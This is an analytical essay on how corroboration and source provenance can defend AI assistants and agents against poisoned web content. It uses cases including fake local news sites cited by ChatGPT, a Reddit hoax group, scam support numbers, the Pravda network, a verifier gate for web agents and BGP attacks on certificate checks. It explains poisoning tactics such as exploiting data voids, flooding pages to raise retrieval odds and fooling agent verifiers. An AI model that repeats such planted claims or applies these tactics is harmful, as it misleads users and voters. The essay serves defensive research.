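The articles were not necessarily false. Most of the sites were openly partisan and linked to sources such as congressional voting records. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns, told NPR that it makes sense for campaigns to adapt their message to chatbots but that posing as news outlets is deceptive. A reader who knew that the Beacon existed to promote McCann would give less weight to its choice of stories, even if every story was accurate.

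### Agreement or a lack of other sources

Judging by NPR's results, ChatGPT more likely cited these sites because it found little else on the subject than because several of them agreed. The ten local sites each covered a different candidate, so they could not corroborate one another. The opinion site about McCann could have supported the Beacon, but NPR's breakdown of the 19 answers mentions no citations of opinion sites. ChatGPT may have read pages that it did not cite, but there is no sign that it counted agreeing sources.

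Little is written about the policy plans of most House challengers, and even less about city council candidates. When NPR asked ChatGPT about five Michigan council candidates covered by the Wolverine State Report, one of the network's sites, the chatbot cited that site every time.

The operator also made the sites easy for chatbots to find and read. The sites explicitly allowed many AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, and each site had a plain-text file listing its articles. Many articles were written as questions and answers so that they would closely match what people ask.

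The web contained other sources on these races. Gemini cited none of the network's sites when asked the same questions, though it declined to answer seven times. Google search did not show the sites on its first page either. Earlier in October, VisionHeight had found at least one of them there, ranked above the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. Google said it had found a policy violation and acted on it, and that its AI features rely on its search rankings. Google's search engine, rather than Gemini itself, may therefore have screened out the sites.

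A citation also does not prove that a site changed the answer. NPR asked one question five more times after OpenAI responded to its findings. ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time, but only sometimes said that McCann had the most detailed plan. The Beacon may have influenced those answers just by publishing a lot about him. An operator can make a candidate's plan look more detailed than a rival's without getting any other source to agree.

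Carnegie Mellon University's *Stealth Partisan Outlets Exploit Trust in Local Journalism* (2026) reports that partisan media operations spent millions of dollars on social media advertisements for sites posing as local news. A site can reach voters without buying advertisements if a chatbot cites it, and one site per race may be enough.

### The president who did not die of rabies

Agreement more plausibly explains a hoax that reached DuckDuckGo's AI-generated search results in June 2026. The results stated that President Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President Vance, who had supposedly died of it too. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) traces the story to r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members invent false stories for AI models to repeat. The group started in January and had 46,000 followers by August, according to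 AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

In the Russian-language report *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством*, Antipov (2026) writes that the hoaxers' fake posts, screenshots and false website helped the story get past filters meant to assess trustworthiness. Antipov says several AI search engines treated the story as true, while Dellinger names only DuckDuckGo's.

Before the hoax, nobody had reason to publish an article saying that Trump did not have rabies. So despite the large amount of news about him, a search for the exact claim could have returned mostly the hoaxers' own material, as with the invented products in the experiment by Yu and colleagues.

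The lack of other reports should have counted heavily against this story. Suppose there is only a 0.1% chance that major newspapers would fail to report a president's death. The lack of coverage then multiplies the odds that he has died by about 0.001. Three independent reports that are each right 80% of the time multiply the odds by 64. Together, these multiply the odds by 0.064, so the claim is less likely than it was before anyone reported it.

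A lack of newspaper coverage is much weaker evidence that a House candidate's affordability plan doesn't exist. If newspapers would cover a real plan only 10% of the time, finding no coverage multiplies the odds that the plan exists by 0.9. An assistant that finds a single source should therefore consider how many others it would expect to find if the claim were true.

The hoax also differs from a Sybil attack, because the accounts may have belonged to many different people. A check that each account had a separate owner would not have stopped people who had openly agreed to spread the same story. Dellinger blames both this coordination and the AI's poor handling of several sources. The models behind DuckDuckGo's AI tools were mostly small, such as GPT-5.4 nano, and in the news experiment reprints swayed small models most easily. But nobody has shown whether one post would have fooled DuckDuckGo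 as easily as many did.

### False numbers for customer support

A campaign called Dark Sourcery targeted people looking for customer support. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), also in Russian, reported in September that Israeli experts had found scammers getting false telephone numbers, email addresses and links into AI answers. The headline names ChatGPT and Gemini. The scammers put their contact details on many kinds of web page, so an assistant that looked for a second source could find the same false details there.

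Two pages are very unlikely to give the same telephone number by chance, as with the matching reports of C. I. Lewis's witnesses, so the number nearly always has a common origin. That origin may be either the company or a scammer, and a hundred matching pages may be no better than two as evidence of which it is.

A lack of other sources could also explain these errors. Many online companies publish no support number, so a search for one may find only the scammers' pages. If a company does publish a number, an assistant can check its official website, which scammers can't change without breaking into it. A test could compare companies that publish a number with companies that don't. If assistants gave false numbers only for companies without a published one, the lack of a genuine source would be the better explanation. If they also gave false numbers when the official one was easy to find,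 the quantity of scam pages might matter, and the test could vary it.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Researchers have debated the same two explanations for the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The sites attract few human readers, so some researchers suspect they are meant for AI, and that the aim is to fill the web with so much propaganda that language models absorb it in training or find it when they search. They call this "LLM grooming".

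An audit published in March 2025 by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, supports this suspicion. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of 450 answers. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi has made a similar argument about fake news sites in general. According to *Miami Herald* columnist Oppenheimer, she says content farms aim to create a "critical mass" of false information that influences chatbots.

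Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025). The four chatbots they tested repeated disinformation in 5% of answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%, usually with a warning that the source was unverified or disputed. The references were concentrated in questions with little reliable coverage. The researchers attributed these results to data voids, subjects on which a search finds few good sources, rather than to successful grooming.

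The two studies' results differ less on how often chatbots cited the network than on how often they repeated its falsehoods. In NewsGuard's audit, 56 of the 450 answers (12%) linked to the network's articles, fairly close to the other study's 8%. NewsGuard asked only about claims the network had spread, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or were written as if by a propagandist. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it will produce more failures than a broader set of questions.

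Neither study can fully separate the two explanations, because neither varied the number of false pages. If a search on an obscure subject finds only Pravda sites, there are no other sources and the ones found all agree. An experiment could separate the explanations by comparing one false page with fifty on a subject that no reliable source covers. Laboratory tests with planted passages suggest that one page would often be enough to mislead the assistant.

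Publishing many pages can also help an operator because each page is another chance to be found, as with the documents planted for Gemini Deep Research. If each page has an independent 2% chance of appearing in the results for a question, a hundred pages give an 87% chance that at least one appears. The assistant may never see the other 99, so this can work without agreement between pages persuading anyone.

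This may have been the purpose of a fake American think tank described in Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*. Its website published a hundred reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days and none with a named author. An advertising firm had built the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. Because the reports were all on one site, they did not appear to come from independent outlets, but they could match many different questions.

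### Assistants that answer anyway

NewsGuard had already audited ten chatbots in 2024 on false stories from a Russian network of 167 websites posing as local news outlets. Lawfare reports that the chatbots repeated such stories 31.75% of the time and failed to recognise sites such as the "Boston Times" as Russian fronts. Unlike the network that NPR investigated, these sites could support one another's false stories, but the audit did not test whether this made the chatbots more likely to repeat them.

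The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites a later NewsGuard audit in which ten chatbots gave false claims in response to 35% of news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard also found that the share of prompts they declined to answer had fallen from 31% to zero, so the share they answered correctly rose too, from about 51% to 65%. The chatbots sometimes based their answers on unreliable pages.

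Rates varied widely around this average. Oppenheimer gives false-claim rates of 10% for Claude, 17% for Gemini, 40% for ChatGPT and 57% for a chatbot called Pi. A lack of reliable pages cannot explain these differences by itself, because the companies had access to largely the same web. The differences must also depend on how each assistant searches and whether it reports that it has found too little.

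More recent evidence is more favorable to chatbots. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an August test, run with NewsGuard, in which chatbots failed less often than search engines. NPR counted a search as a failure if the relevant links on the first page offered only false information, which is very close to a data void. The chatbots' lower failure rate suggests that they sometimes avoided a falsehood even when an ordinary search would have found nothing to contradict it. However, they cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines linked to them.

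If the main problem is a lack of other sources, removing duplicates will not solve it. Deduplication would have left the Kalamazoo Beacon in place, because the site had no duplicates. An assistant could instead have told the user that its information about McCann came from a weeks-old site that covered nobody else.

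## Security checks that require several channels to agree

An AI agent that pays a bill based on one doubtful website may not get the money back, so some security systems act only when several channels support the same fact. This adds protection only to the extent that deceiving all the channels is harder than deceiving one.

### A gate between an AI agent and its tools

*Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) presents an approval gate for agents that read screenshots, documents and web pages and then click, type or send email. Such an agent can do harm without following any instructions planted by an attacker. For example, if the user asks it to pay an electricity bill and it mistakes another page for the electricity company's, it may pay there.

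The agent's model can propose actions, but the gate ignores whatever the model asserts about the page. The process has four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as clicking a button.
2. A fixed list supplies the facts that must hold for that kind of action. For a click, the button must exist at that position, fit the user's task and come from a safe source.
3. Simple programs called verifiers examine the page. Each issues findings, which record what it found, where, with what confidence and whether the content has a trusted origin.
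4. The gate allows the action only if findings support every fact on the list. It asks the user if the evidence is incomplete and the action is reversible, and it blocks the action if the evidence contradicts it or a required record of origin is missing.

One verifier reads the page's code and another reads the text in a screenshot. A third reads the accessibility tree, a description of the page that browsers provide for screen readers.

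The gate has a stricter rule for facts about origin. It accepts that content is trustworthy only if at least one verifier marks the origin as trusted and none marks it as untrusted. Unlike in a majority vote, one verifier can therefore block an action even if all the others trust the origin. But a verifier that issues no finding blocks nothing, so an attacker might succeed by fooling one verifier and giving the others nothing to assess.

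### When false-acceptance rates multiply

If two verifiers wrongly accept a false fact with probabilities ε₁ and ε₂, and their errors are independent, the probability that both accept it is

ε₁ × ε₂

If two verifiers err independently and each is wrong in 5% of attacks, both are wrong in 0.25% of attacks. Zhang and colleagues multiply error rates in the same way for any number of verifiers, counting only those that issue a finding about the fact. They require only that each pair of verifiers is independent, which is not quite enough to justify the multiplication for three or more. Three verifiers with 5% error rates could meet that condition and still all be wrong together 0.25% of the time, while multiplying their error rates gives 0.0125%.

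A larger problem is that one attacker may write the page that all the verifiers read. Suppose he writes 400 pages, and two verifiers, one reading the code and the other a screenshot, each wrongly accept 20 of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one page should fool both. But a misleading label in the code usually appears in the screenshot too, so a page that fools one verifier is likely to fool the other. If 16 of the 20 pages that fool the code verifier also fool the screenshot verifier, 4% of all the pages fool both. If all 20 do, the figure is 5%, and the second verifier has added no protection. An attacker who can test his pages beforehand would do better still, because he would use only the ones that fool both.

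The verifiers may also agree without either making a mistake. If a fraudulent page claims to be the electricity company's billing site in both its code and its visible text, both verifiers can accurately report that claim. Their agreement is good evidence of what the page contains but not of who runs it. The gate therefore relies on three things that the page's author should not be able to change: the user's instruction, the browser's or operating system's record of where the page came from, and lists of approved addresses kept outside the page. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the product no longer applies if an attacker controls the code, image, accessibility tree and record of origin together.

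### Tests against several verifiers at once

Using more than one verifier helped in the tests. The gate let through 40% of the attacks that relied on a false belief rather than a planted instruction when it used only one verifier. With all three, it blocked all 140 unsafe actions and allowed all 60 legitimate tasks.

The researchers also tried 1,700 attacks of 17 kinds on the individual verifiers. After they added four safeguards, none got past the gate. Four of the 17 kinds still got past the accessibility-tree verifier in all 400 attempts, so the other verifiers must have stopped them. But when the researchers removed the safeguard against look-alike characters, all 100 attacks of that kind got through the gate. Using several verifiers therefore doesn't guarantee protection against a weakness in one of them.

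In the joint-channel tests, each attack targeted two verifiers together:

| Verifiers under attack | Attacks | Attacks that passed the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Both with the new safeguards | 300 | 0 |
| Both without them | 100 | 100 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gate's security depends on strengthening each channel, not on independence alone. The results support the need for strong channels, but they don't test independence. When tested separately against these kinds of attack, the safeguarded verifiers had never failed and the unprotected ones had always failed. The rates of joint failure would therefore be the same whether the errors were independent or perfectly correlated. A more informative test would use attacks that fool each verifier some of the time and count how often they fool both.

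Even if all 300 attempts failed, the true success rate could be as high as about 1.3% by the statistical method the researchers use elsewhere. That is about five times the 0.25% in the example.

Another experiment shows how much the security check depends on the records of origin. In 493 attempts, changing the content of pages never got past the software that read them, but removing or renaming the fields that described the evidence succeeded in 428 of 600. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker who could alter those fields would already have broken into the system's infrastructure.

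The list of approved addresses was useful because it did not depend on the page. In 30 tasks designed to mislead an AI judge, GPT-5.4 allowed seven unsafe actions and the gate allowed none. The judge did worst when the user's own instruction named a plausible but unapproved billing site, because visiting the site was then what the user had asked for. Checking the page again would not have shown whether the site was genuine. However, in a test with a live browser, the gate referred five of 35 legitimate tasks to the user because it could not verify the address.

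Corroboration also can't help when nobody thought to check a fact. When GPT-5.4 drafted lists of facts to check for 12 new tools, it included only 46% of those that experts considered necessary, or 88% under a more lenient comparison. The lists were complete only after further testing and expert review.

### Checking who controls a website

The browser's record of a page's address depends in turn on the certificate system. A secure website presents a certificate, a signed file that links its domain name to its encryption key. Companies and non-profits called certificate authorities issue these files, but must first check that the applicant controls the name. Let's Encrypt (2020), the largest authority, explains that they usually ask the applicant to put a particular file or token in a set place, then look for it there.

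An attacker can pass this check by diverting the authority's request. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of internet addresses they can deliver traffic to. These announcements are unsigned, so an attacker who controls a network can announce a block that belongs to someone else. Networks that accept the announcement then send traffic for those addresses to the attacker. If that traffic includes the authority's request, the attacker's server supplies the expected token and the authority issues a certificate for a site the attacker does not control. The attacker can use the certificate to impersonate the site or decrypt its visitors' traffic.

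Cloudflare reports that researchers used such attacks to obtain certificates from the top five authorities for domains they did not own. Criminals did the same in 2022 and stole cryptocurrency worth millions of dollars, according to Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?*

The remedy is to repeat the check from distant places, a procedure called multi-perspective issuance corroboration. Let's Encrypt began doing this in February 2020. *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let’s Encrypt* (Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues) describes the original arrangement. The check had to succeed from the authority's own data centre and from at least two of three remote locations, in Oregon, Ohio and Frankfurt. About 1% of legitimate requests failed, mostly because of configuration errors or changes that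 had not yet reached every part of the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into addresses. Retrying usually worked.

### What the rule requires

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, made the procedure a general rule in August 2024. Its *Latest Baseline Requirements* phase it in as follows.

| From | Minimum remote locations | Other conditions |
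|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2025 | 2 | The authority may issue a certificate even if too many locations fail to confirm |
| 15 September 2025 | 2 | The authority must refuse if too many locations fail to confirm |
| 15 March 2026 | 3 | The confirming locations must also span at least two registry regions |
| 15 June 2026 | 4 | Same as in March 2026 |
| 15 December 2026 | 5 | Same as in March 2026 |

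If an authority uses two to five remote locations, one is allowed to fail to confirm the result, and if it uses six or more, two are. From 15 December 2026, an authority that uses the minimum of five remote locations will therefore need confirmation from its primary location and at least four of the remote ones.

All the locations must be at least 500 km apart. The registry regions are the areas served by different regional internet registries, which allocate internet addresses. In *Clarification on multiple RIR requirement for MPIC* (Bonjean, 2026), a discussion among the Forum's members, one participant remembered the rule as requiring addresses allocated by different registries. Others replied that the physical location of equipment is a much better guide to how traffic reaches it. A company can use addresses from one registry all over the world, so addresses from different registries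 would not show that an attacker had to divert traffic in different places.

The rule also bars locations from sharing a DNS cache, a store of earlier lookups, because an attacker who corrupted it through one location would mislead the others too. An authority can retry a failed check repeatedly, but it cannot count confirmations from earlier attempts. This prevents an attacker from passing the check by capturing the locations one at a time, much as Douceur wanted a network to test all its identities at the same time.

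### Why a local attack fails

The rule is meant to stop attacks in which the attacker announces exactly the same block of addresses as the victim. Other networks then have two routes to choose from, and many choose the shorter one. Networks near the attacker therefore tend to send their traffic to him, while those near the victim still reach the real site. A check from a network near the victim finds no token, because the real owner did not request a certificate.

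Birge-Lee, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Evaluate MPIC Security using Real-World BGP Announcements*, measured how well this works. They launched nearly 1,500 attacks on the real internet against blocks of addresses that they owned, and recorded which of 106 cloud locations the attacks captured. For each victim, they calculated resilience, the share of attackers who could not obtain a false certificate:

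R = 1 − S/A

A is the number of attackers and S is the number who succeed. The table gives the median across victims when routes have no cryptographic protection. The arrangements without a named authority are the best the researchers found.

| Arrangement | Median resilience |
|---|---|
| One location | At most 53% |
| Primary and five remote locations, one may fail | At least 92% |
| Primary and six remote locations, two may fail | At least 90% |
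| Let's Encrypt: primary and four remote locations, one may fail | 82% |
| Cloudflare: eight locations, all must agree | 97% |

These locations can do better than independent ones. If an attacker had an independent 47% chance of capturing each location, the arrangement with six remote locations would stop about 86% of attacks. The best such arrangement stopped at least 90% with each of the three cloud providers, and 100% with Microsoft's Azure. This is probably because an attacker who is close to one location is far from another, so capturing one makes capturing the other less likely. Agreement between such locations is especially strong evidence, like agreement between Barnett's two students who never make the same mistake. But the comparison is rough, because it uses medians and the researchers chose the best arrangements after seeing the results. All the attackers and victims were also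 in one hosting company's data centres.

Grouping remote locations in fewer regions can be more resilient than spreading them as widely as possible. If the check allows two remote locations to fail, an attacker can ignore a region that has only two. Many of the most resilient arrangements had three remote locations in each of two regions and the primary in a third, so an attacker has to capture at least one location in each of the three regions.

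The measurements did not include attacks on DNS, in which an attacker diverts the lookups that tell each location where to find the site. Cimaszewski and colleagues found that including DNS multiplied the number of address blocks an attacker could target by five. In their simulations, which also accounted for existing protections, Let's Encrypt's arrangement at the time still had a median resilience of 88%, compared with 76% for a single location.

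### Attacks that reach every vantage point

An attacker can avoid competing with the victim's route by announcing a narrower block of addresses. Suppose the victim announces 1,024 addresses and the attacker announces only the 256 that include the website. Routers prefer the more specific announcement regardless of distance, so traffic from almost everywhere may go to the attacker. Checks from every location then return the attacker's token, and checking from more locations only repeats the false result.

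Other defences limit this attack. Networks usually reject announcements of fewer than 256 addresses, so an attacker can't usefully announce part of a block that size. Some owners also use a system called RPKI to publish signed records of which network may announce their addresses and how small the announced block may be. Cimaszewski and colleagues found that 89.5% of the blocks they considered either were the minimum size or had such a record. The records help only if other networks check them, and Birge-Lee and colleagues warn that permitting too small a block can leave an opening. Public monitoring services can also detect attacks more easily when they affect the whole internet.

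An attacker who intercepts traffic close to a website doesn't need to make a false announcement to the wider internet. ValdikSS (2023), in *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode*, reported such an attack on jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service with servers in Germany. The attacker obtained several certificates from Let's Encrypt and used them to read encrypted connections. The operators discovered this only because one of the certificates expired. The report, as quoted in *Presumed gov MitM discovered due to expired LE certs*, found that traffic was redirected inside the hosting provider's network and that this may have lasted up to six months.

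Let's Encrypt had been checking from several locations for three years by then. Requests from Oregon and Frankfurt take different routes, but they all end up at the company that hosts the site. An attacker inside that company's network can answer all of them, so checking from more locations would not help.

*Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* proposes using a different kind of channel through RFC 8657, an earlier standard by the same author. The standard lets a domain's owner publish a DNS record that names the account allowed to obtain certificates. If another company runs the domain's DNS and the record is signed, an attacker at the hosting company cannot get a certificate just by answering requests to the website. The Forum will require all certificate authorities to obey such records from 15 March 2027.

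### The cost of capturing another channel

An additional channel protects against an attacker only if capturing it makes the attack harder or riskier. He may need more money, a better-connected network or a break-in at another company, or he may face a greater risk of discovery. An attacker who has diverted traffic near Frankfurt usually needs a wider attack to divert traffic near Oregon as well, unless he already controls the site's hosting network.

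For the web agent, an attacker can easily control both the code and the screenshot, because both come from the same page. The safeguards on each verifier make the attack somewhat harder, since he must find a page that defeats all of them, but he can look for one on his own computer without alerting anyone. Controlling an address on the approved list is much harder, because he would have to take over someone else's site.

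The number of channels can therefore be a poor guide to security. Suppose an attacker needs 1, 1 and 20 units of effort to capture three channels. He would need 22 units to defeat a rule that requires all three, but only 2 to defeat one that tolerates a single failure, because he could skip the hardest channel. If the rule tolerated one failure but always required the hardest channel, he would need 21. Certificate authorities always require their primary location to agree, although it is not necessarily the hardest to capture. The gate does the same for an approved address when an action requires one.

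If a single 1-unit attack captures all three channels, no voting rule can make the attack harder. This could happen to the gate if an attacker obtained a false certificate for the electricity company's domain and diverted the user's traffic. The attacker's page would then appear under the approved address, and the browser's record of its origin would agree with the code and the screenshot.

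## Tracing a claim back through its chain of sources

Since text alone cannot in general show whether two reports are independent, an overseer needs some record of where they came from. Scholars of hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, have kept such records for more than a thousand years. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) adapts their methods to AI systems in which a program extracts a claim from a document, a model rewrites it and another model uses it to answer a question.

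### How hadith scholars judged a report

A hadith consists of a text and an *isnad*, the list of people who passed the text on, from the original authority to the collector. Critics of the ninth and tenth centuries wrote large works assessing these transmitters. They judged each person's integrity (whether they could be trusted not to lie) and precision (how accurately they remembered and repeated things). A single weak transmitter or a gap lowered the grade of the whole chain.

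Critics also looked for corroboration. Yaqeen Institute's *Authenticating Hadith and the History of Hadith Criticism* compares this to a student who misses a class and hears from a classmate that the exam date has changed. The student will ask others who were there and doubt the news if none of them heard it.

Several chains for one hadith may run through a single person, whom historians call a common link. Suppose ten collectors name ten different teachers, but all ten teachers learned the report from the same man. The chains are good evidence that he taught it, but only his word supports the part of the chain before him. The historian Joseph Schacht argued in the twentieth century that common links had circulated such reports and invented the names before their own. Harald Motzki saw them instead as the first systematic collectors and teachers. Muslim critics had recognised common links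 since the second century of Islam, according to *The common link theory in hadith*.

The strongest class of report, *mutawatir*, is meant to rule out this weakness. The scholar al-Khatib defined it as a report from so many people that they could not plausibly have conspired to lie, or colluded in the time it took to spread. Later handbooks require such numbers in every generation of the chain, so a report that narrows to one common link does not qualify. *Notes on the Term Mutawātir and Its Reception in Hadīth Criticism* (2009) traces how scholars took the class from theology and legal theory and later applied it to hadith. According to *The Continuity of Transmission (al-Tawātur) in Ḥadīth*, no hadith meets the definition. The test is whether collusion is feasible, so a thousand social media accounts would fail it if one person could run them all.

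### What the system records and grades

Raja uses "narrator" for anything that originates, changes or passes on a claim, such as a textbook, a program that extracts text, a particular version of a model or a human contributor. For each claim, the system stores an ordered list of its narrators, with each narrator's version and when it handled the claim.

A separate register records whether each narrator is graded reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected. Each grade applies to one subject, because a model that handles historical dates well may make mistakes with equations. Audits and human reviews can raise or lower a grade, and a new version of a model starts without one.

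The worst narrator then determines the grade of the chain:

- **Sound:** the record is complete and every narrator is reliable.
- **Good:** the record is complete, but at least one narrator is only acceptable or has no grade.
- **Weak:** a narrator is weak or a step is missing from the record.
- **Fabricated:** a narrator is rejected, for example because it is a known source of prompt injection.

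Another program checks whether the claim contradicts the knowledge base. If the claim doesn't, the system serves it if its chain is sound, serves it with a caveat if the chain is good, and holds it until corroboration arrives if the chain is weak. If a claim with a sound chain contradicts the knowledge base, the system sends the contradiction to a human reviewer, because the knowledge base may contain an error.

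Grading a chain by its worst narrator understates the risk in long chains. If four narrators each pass a claim on correctly 95% of the time and err independently, the claim arrives intact only 81% of the time, yet the chain gets the same grade as one with a single such narrator.

### When another chain raises the grade

A weak chain can receive a higher grade if another chain supports the same claim. The two chains must share no narrator, model family or upstream source, and at least one supporting chain must meet a minimum grade.

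Suppose a system takes a statement about momentum from a reliable textbook, but a weak model from family X extracts it. The chain is weak, so the system holds back the claim. A second chain for the same claim starts from a textbook by a different author and publisher, and passes through different software and an acceptable model from family Y. This chain is good, and the two chains share nothing that the test examines. The system therefore raises the original record from weak to good and can serve the claim with a caveat.

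In this case the system could have served the claim from the good chain alone, so corroboration only raises the weak record to the better one's grade. The released software never raises a claim above "good", according to its PyPI download page, *Isnād–Rijāl Framework*.

The same page describes an example in which a shared link blocks the rise. Three chains that appear to agree, with five transmitters between them, all trace back to one source at NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, so the software displays a warning instead of a consensus. It would also not raise the momentum claim if both textbooks had passed through models from family X. This is stricter than the evidence requires, because the textbooks would still be separate sources and only the risk of misreading them would be shared.

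### Three collections and eight negative controls

Raja tested this rule on pairs of matching statements from three collections.

| Collection | Pairs tested | Pairs that raised a grade | Negative controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductions to 12 articles, with exact matches | 136 | 68 | None |
| English and Simple English Wikipedia, 30 topics | 603 | 603 | 8 of 8 passed |
| Two physics textbooks | 104 | 104 | None |

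The software left the grade unchanged in all eight negative controls, which were cases where the grade should not rise. Two involved dependence, one through a shared model family and the other through a shared upstream source. In the other six, there was no matching text, the collection was empty, there were too few independent chains, the supporting chains had too low a grade, the original chain contained a rejected narrator, or the claim had already reached the cap.

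These results show that the software follows its rule, but not that the rule identifies independent evidence. Simple English articles are often simplified versions of the ordinary English ones, as Raja acknowledges, so some of the 603 upgrades were probably based on rewrites rather than independent sources. When Raja inspected a small sample of the Wikipedia matches, only 65% clearly stated the same fact, yet the software had raised the grade for every pair tested. The textbooks are a better test of independence because they have different authors and publishers.

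Raja created the weak chains by giving one narrator a weak grade, so the tests included no naturally weak chains. The tests also did not measure whether raised claims were true more often than others. Collusion between AI agents is outside the system's scope.

A larger experiment, on 20,000 physics claims, tested the grading without corroboration because too few claims matched between sources. Raja corrupted some of the claims, and the system served none of those. But it served only 4.8% of all the evaluation claims, mainly because its contradiction checker was inconclusive on most real text. The grading also missed the worst of four narrators, which corrupted 18% of the claims it handled, because too few of that narrator's claims were available to audit. Raja could not show that the system was more accurate than a simpler one serving the same share of claims, and has not tested the system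 in live use.

### Inferring copying from shared mistakes

Most websites don't record where they got their information. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) infers copying between sites from their answers to many questions.

Suppose each site is wrong on 20% of questions and every question has 100 equally likely wrong answers. A site that copies takes 80% of its answers from the other site and finds the rest independently. The table shows how two sites' answers to one question change the odds that one copied the other.

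| Answers from the two sites | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Odds of copying multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same right answer | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.0004 | 0.160 | 400 |
| Different answers | 0.360 | 0.072 | 0.2 |

Two good sites often agree because both are right, but they rarely make the same mistake by chance. If the probability that one copied the other starts at 20%, ten shared right answers raise it to 61%, while one shared wrong answer raises it to 99%.

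A shared mistake is much weaker evidence of copying when there are few ways to be wrong or when the mistake is common. On a yes-or-no question, a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by only 4.2. If half of all errors on a question are the same misconception, finding it on two sites multiplies the odds by 8.2.

The method depends on identifying wrong answers, which is also the overseer's goal. Dong and colleagues therefore alternate between estimating who copies whom and estimating which answers are true. In their example, five sources give the employers of five researchers, but two of the sources copy a third that is often wrong. A majority vote gets three employers wrong. The method initially assigns a probability of 0.87 to copying between two independent sources because they agree on three answers. Once those answers are provisionally treated as true, that probability falls to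 0.18, while the probability of copying among the sources that share errors stays high. This version gets four employers right, and one that also estimates each source's accuracy gets all five.

*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) adds a clue about which of two sources copied the other. The copier is probably the one whose accuracy on the answers they share differs greatly from its accuracy on the rest of its answers.

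Dong and colleagues tested the method on author lists from 877 online bookstores, checking 100 books against their covers. A majority vote was right for 71% of the books. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%, and allowing for accuracy and similar spellings as well raised it to 89%. An earlier method that discounts every source for possible dependence, without trying to identify copiers, also reached 83%. The test did not check whether the method had correctly identified the copiers.

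The method is much weaker against an adversary who avoids shared mistakes, especially one who needs only one lie and can hide it among accurate reports. In a simulation with 25 honest sources, a thousand false sources that copied all their answers from one another could not change any accepted answers. But four false sources could change one answer if they copied only 80% of the answers of a source that was right about everything except the target claim. Changing five answers took more than 700 such sources.

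### Combining estimates when dependence is unknown

Engineers who combine sensor data can allow for dependence between estimates without guessing its extent. Vehicles that exchange estimates of a pedestrian's position, for example, may receive their own measurements back as part of another vehicle's estimate. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) explains a rule for combining estimates that never overstates the certainty of the result, however the estimates depend on each other.

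Let V₁ and V₂ be the variances of two estimates, meaning their expected squared errors. If the errors are independent, the best combination has a variance V given by

1/V = 1/V₁ + 1/V₂

Covariance intersection instead uses

1/V = w/V₁ + (1−w)/V₂

where w is a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to make V as small as possible. Because the weights add up to one, the rule never adds the full information from both estimates.

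If two estimates each have variance 1, the formula for independent errors gives the combined estimate a variance of 0.5, while covariance intersection gives 1. The true variance of their average is (1+r)/2, where r is the correlation between the errors. This is 0.5 if the errors are uncorrelated but 1 if they are identical, so a rule that must hold for every correlation cannot guarantee a variance below 1. If the variances are 1 and 4, covariance intersection uses only the better estimate, although combining the two would give a variance of 0.8 if their errors were independent.

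The rule can do better when the estimates are accurate in different directions. Suppose one vehicle's estimate has a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and another's has the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in each direction, so the combined estimate is much better overall than either vehicle's own. If the errors were known to be independent, the variance could be 0.9.

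A better formula cannot recover this lost precision. In *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates*, Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025) prove that covariance intersection is the best weighted combination of two unbiased estimates that never claims too much certainty, even when each estimate covers only part of what the user wants to know. *State Estimation* (2026) describes its drawback as being unable to exploit independent information. The remedy is to learn more about the correlation, and *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) treats the lost precision as a reason to measure it.

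If an overseer were equally cautious about yes-or-no claims, it would treat ten agreeing reports as one even if they were independent. That would cause the same kind of loss as the instruction to count each source once did.

Covariance intersection also assumes that each source reports its uncertainty honestly. When the estimates are single numbers, the rule keeps the one with the smaller reported variance. An adversary who falsely reports a variance of 0.01 would therefore displace an honest source's estimate that has a variance of 1.

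### Forged records and hidden causes

Raja's system can detect a missing step only if other evidence shows that the step occurred. A website that copies a report and presents it as its own research supplies a short chain with no visible gap. If the website disclosed the copying, the overseer would see that the two reports share a source and would not count them as corroborating each other. An adversary can also invent separate origins for several reports. Schacht believed that people had done something similar with hadith, extending chains back to more authoritative figures and adding transmitters in later versions.

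Software that records each step as it happens makes such forgery harder within one organisation, but it cannot show what happened to a document before it reached that organisation. Keeping one report from each chain of copies, as in the news experiment, has the same limit if the links between the copies are missing.

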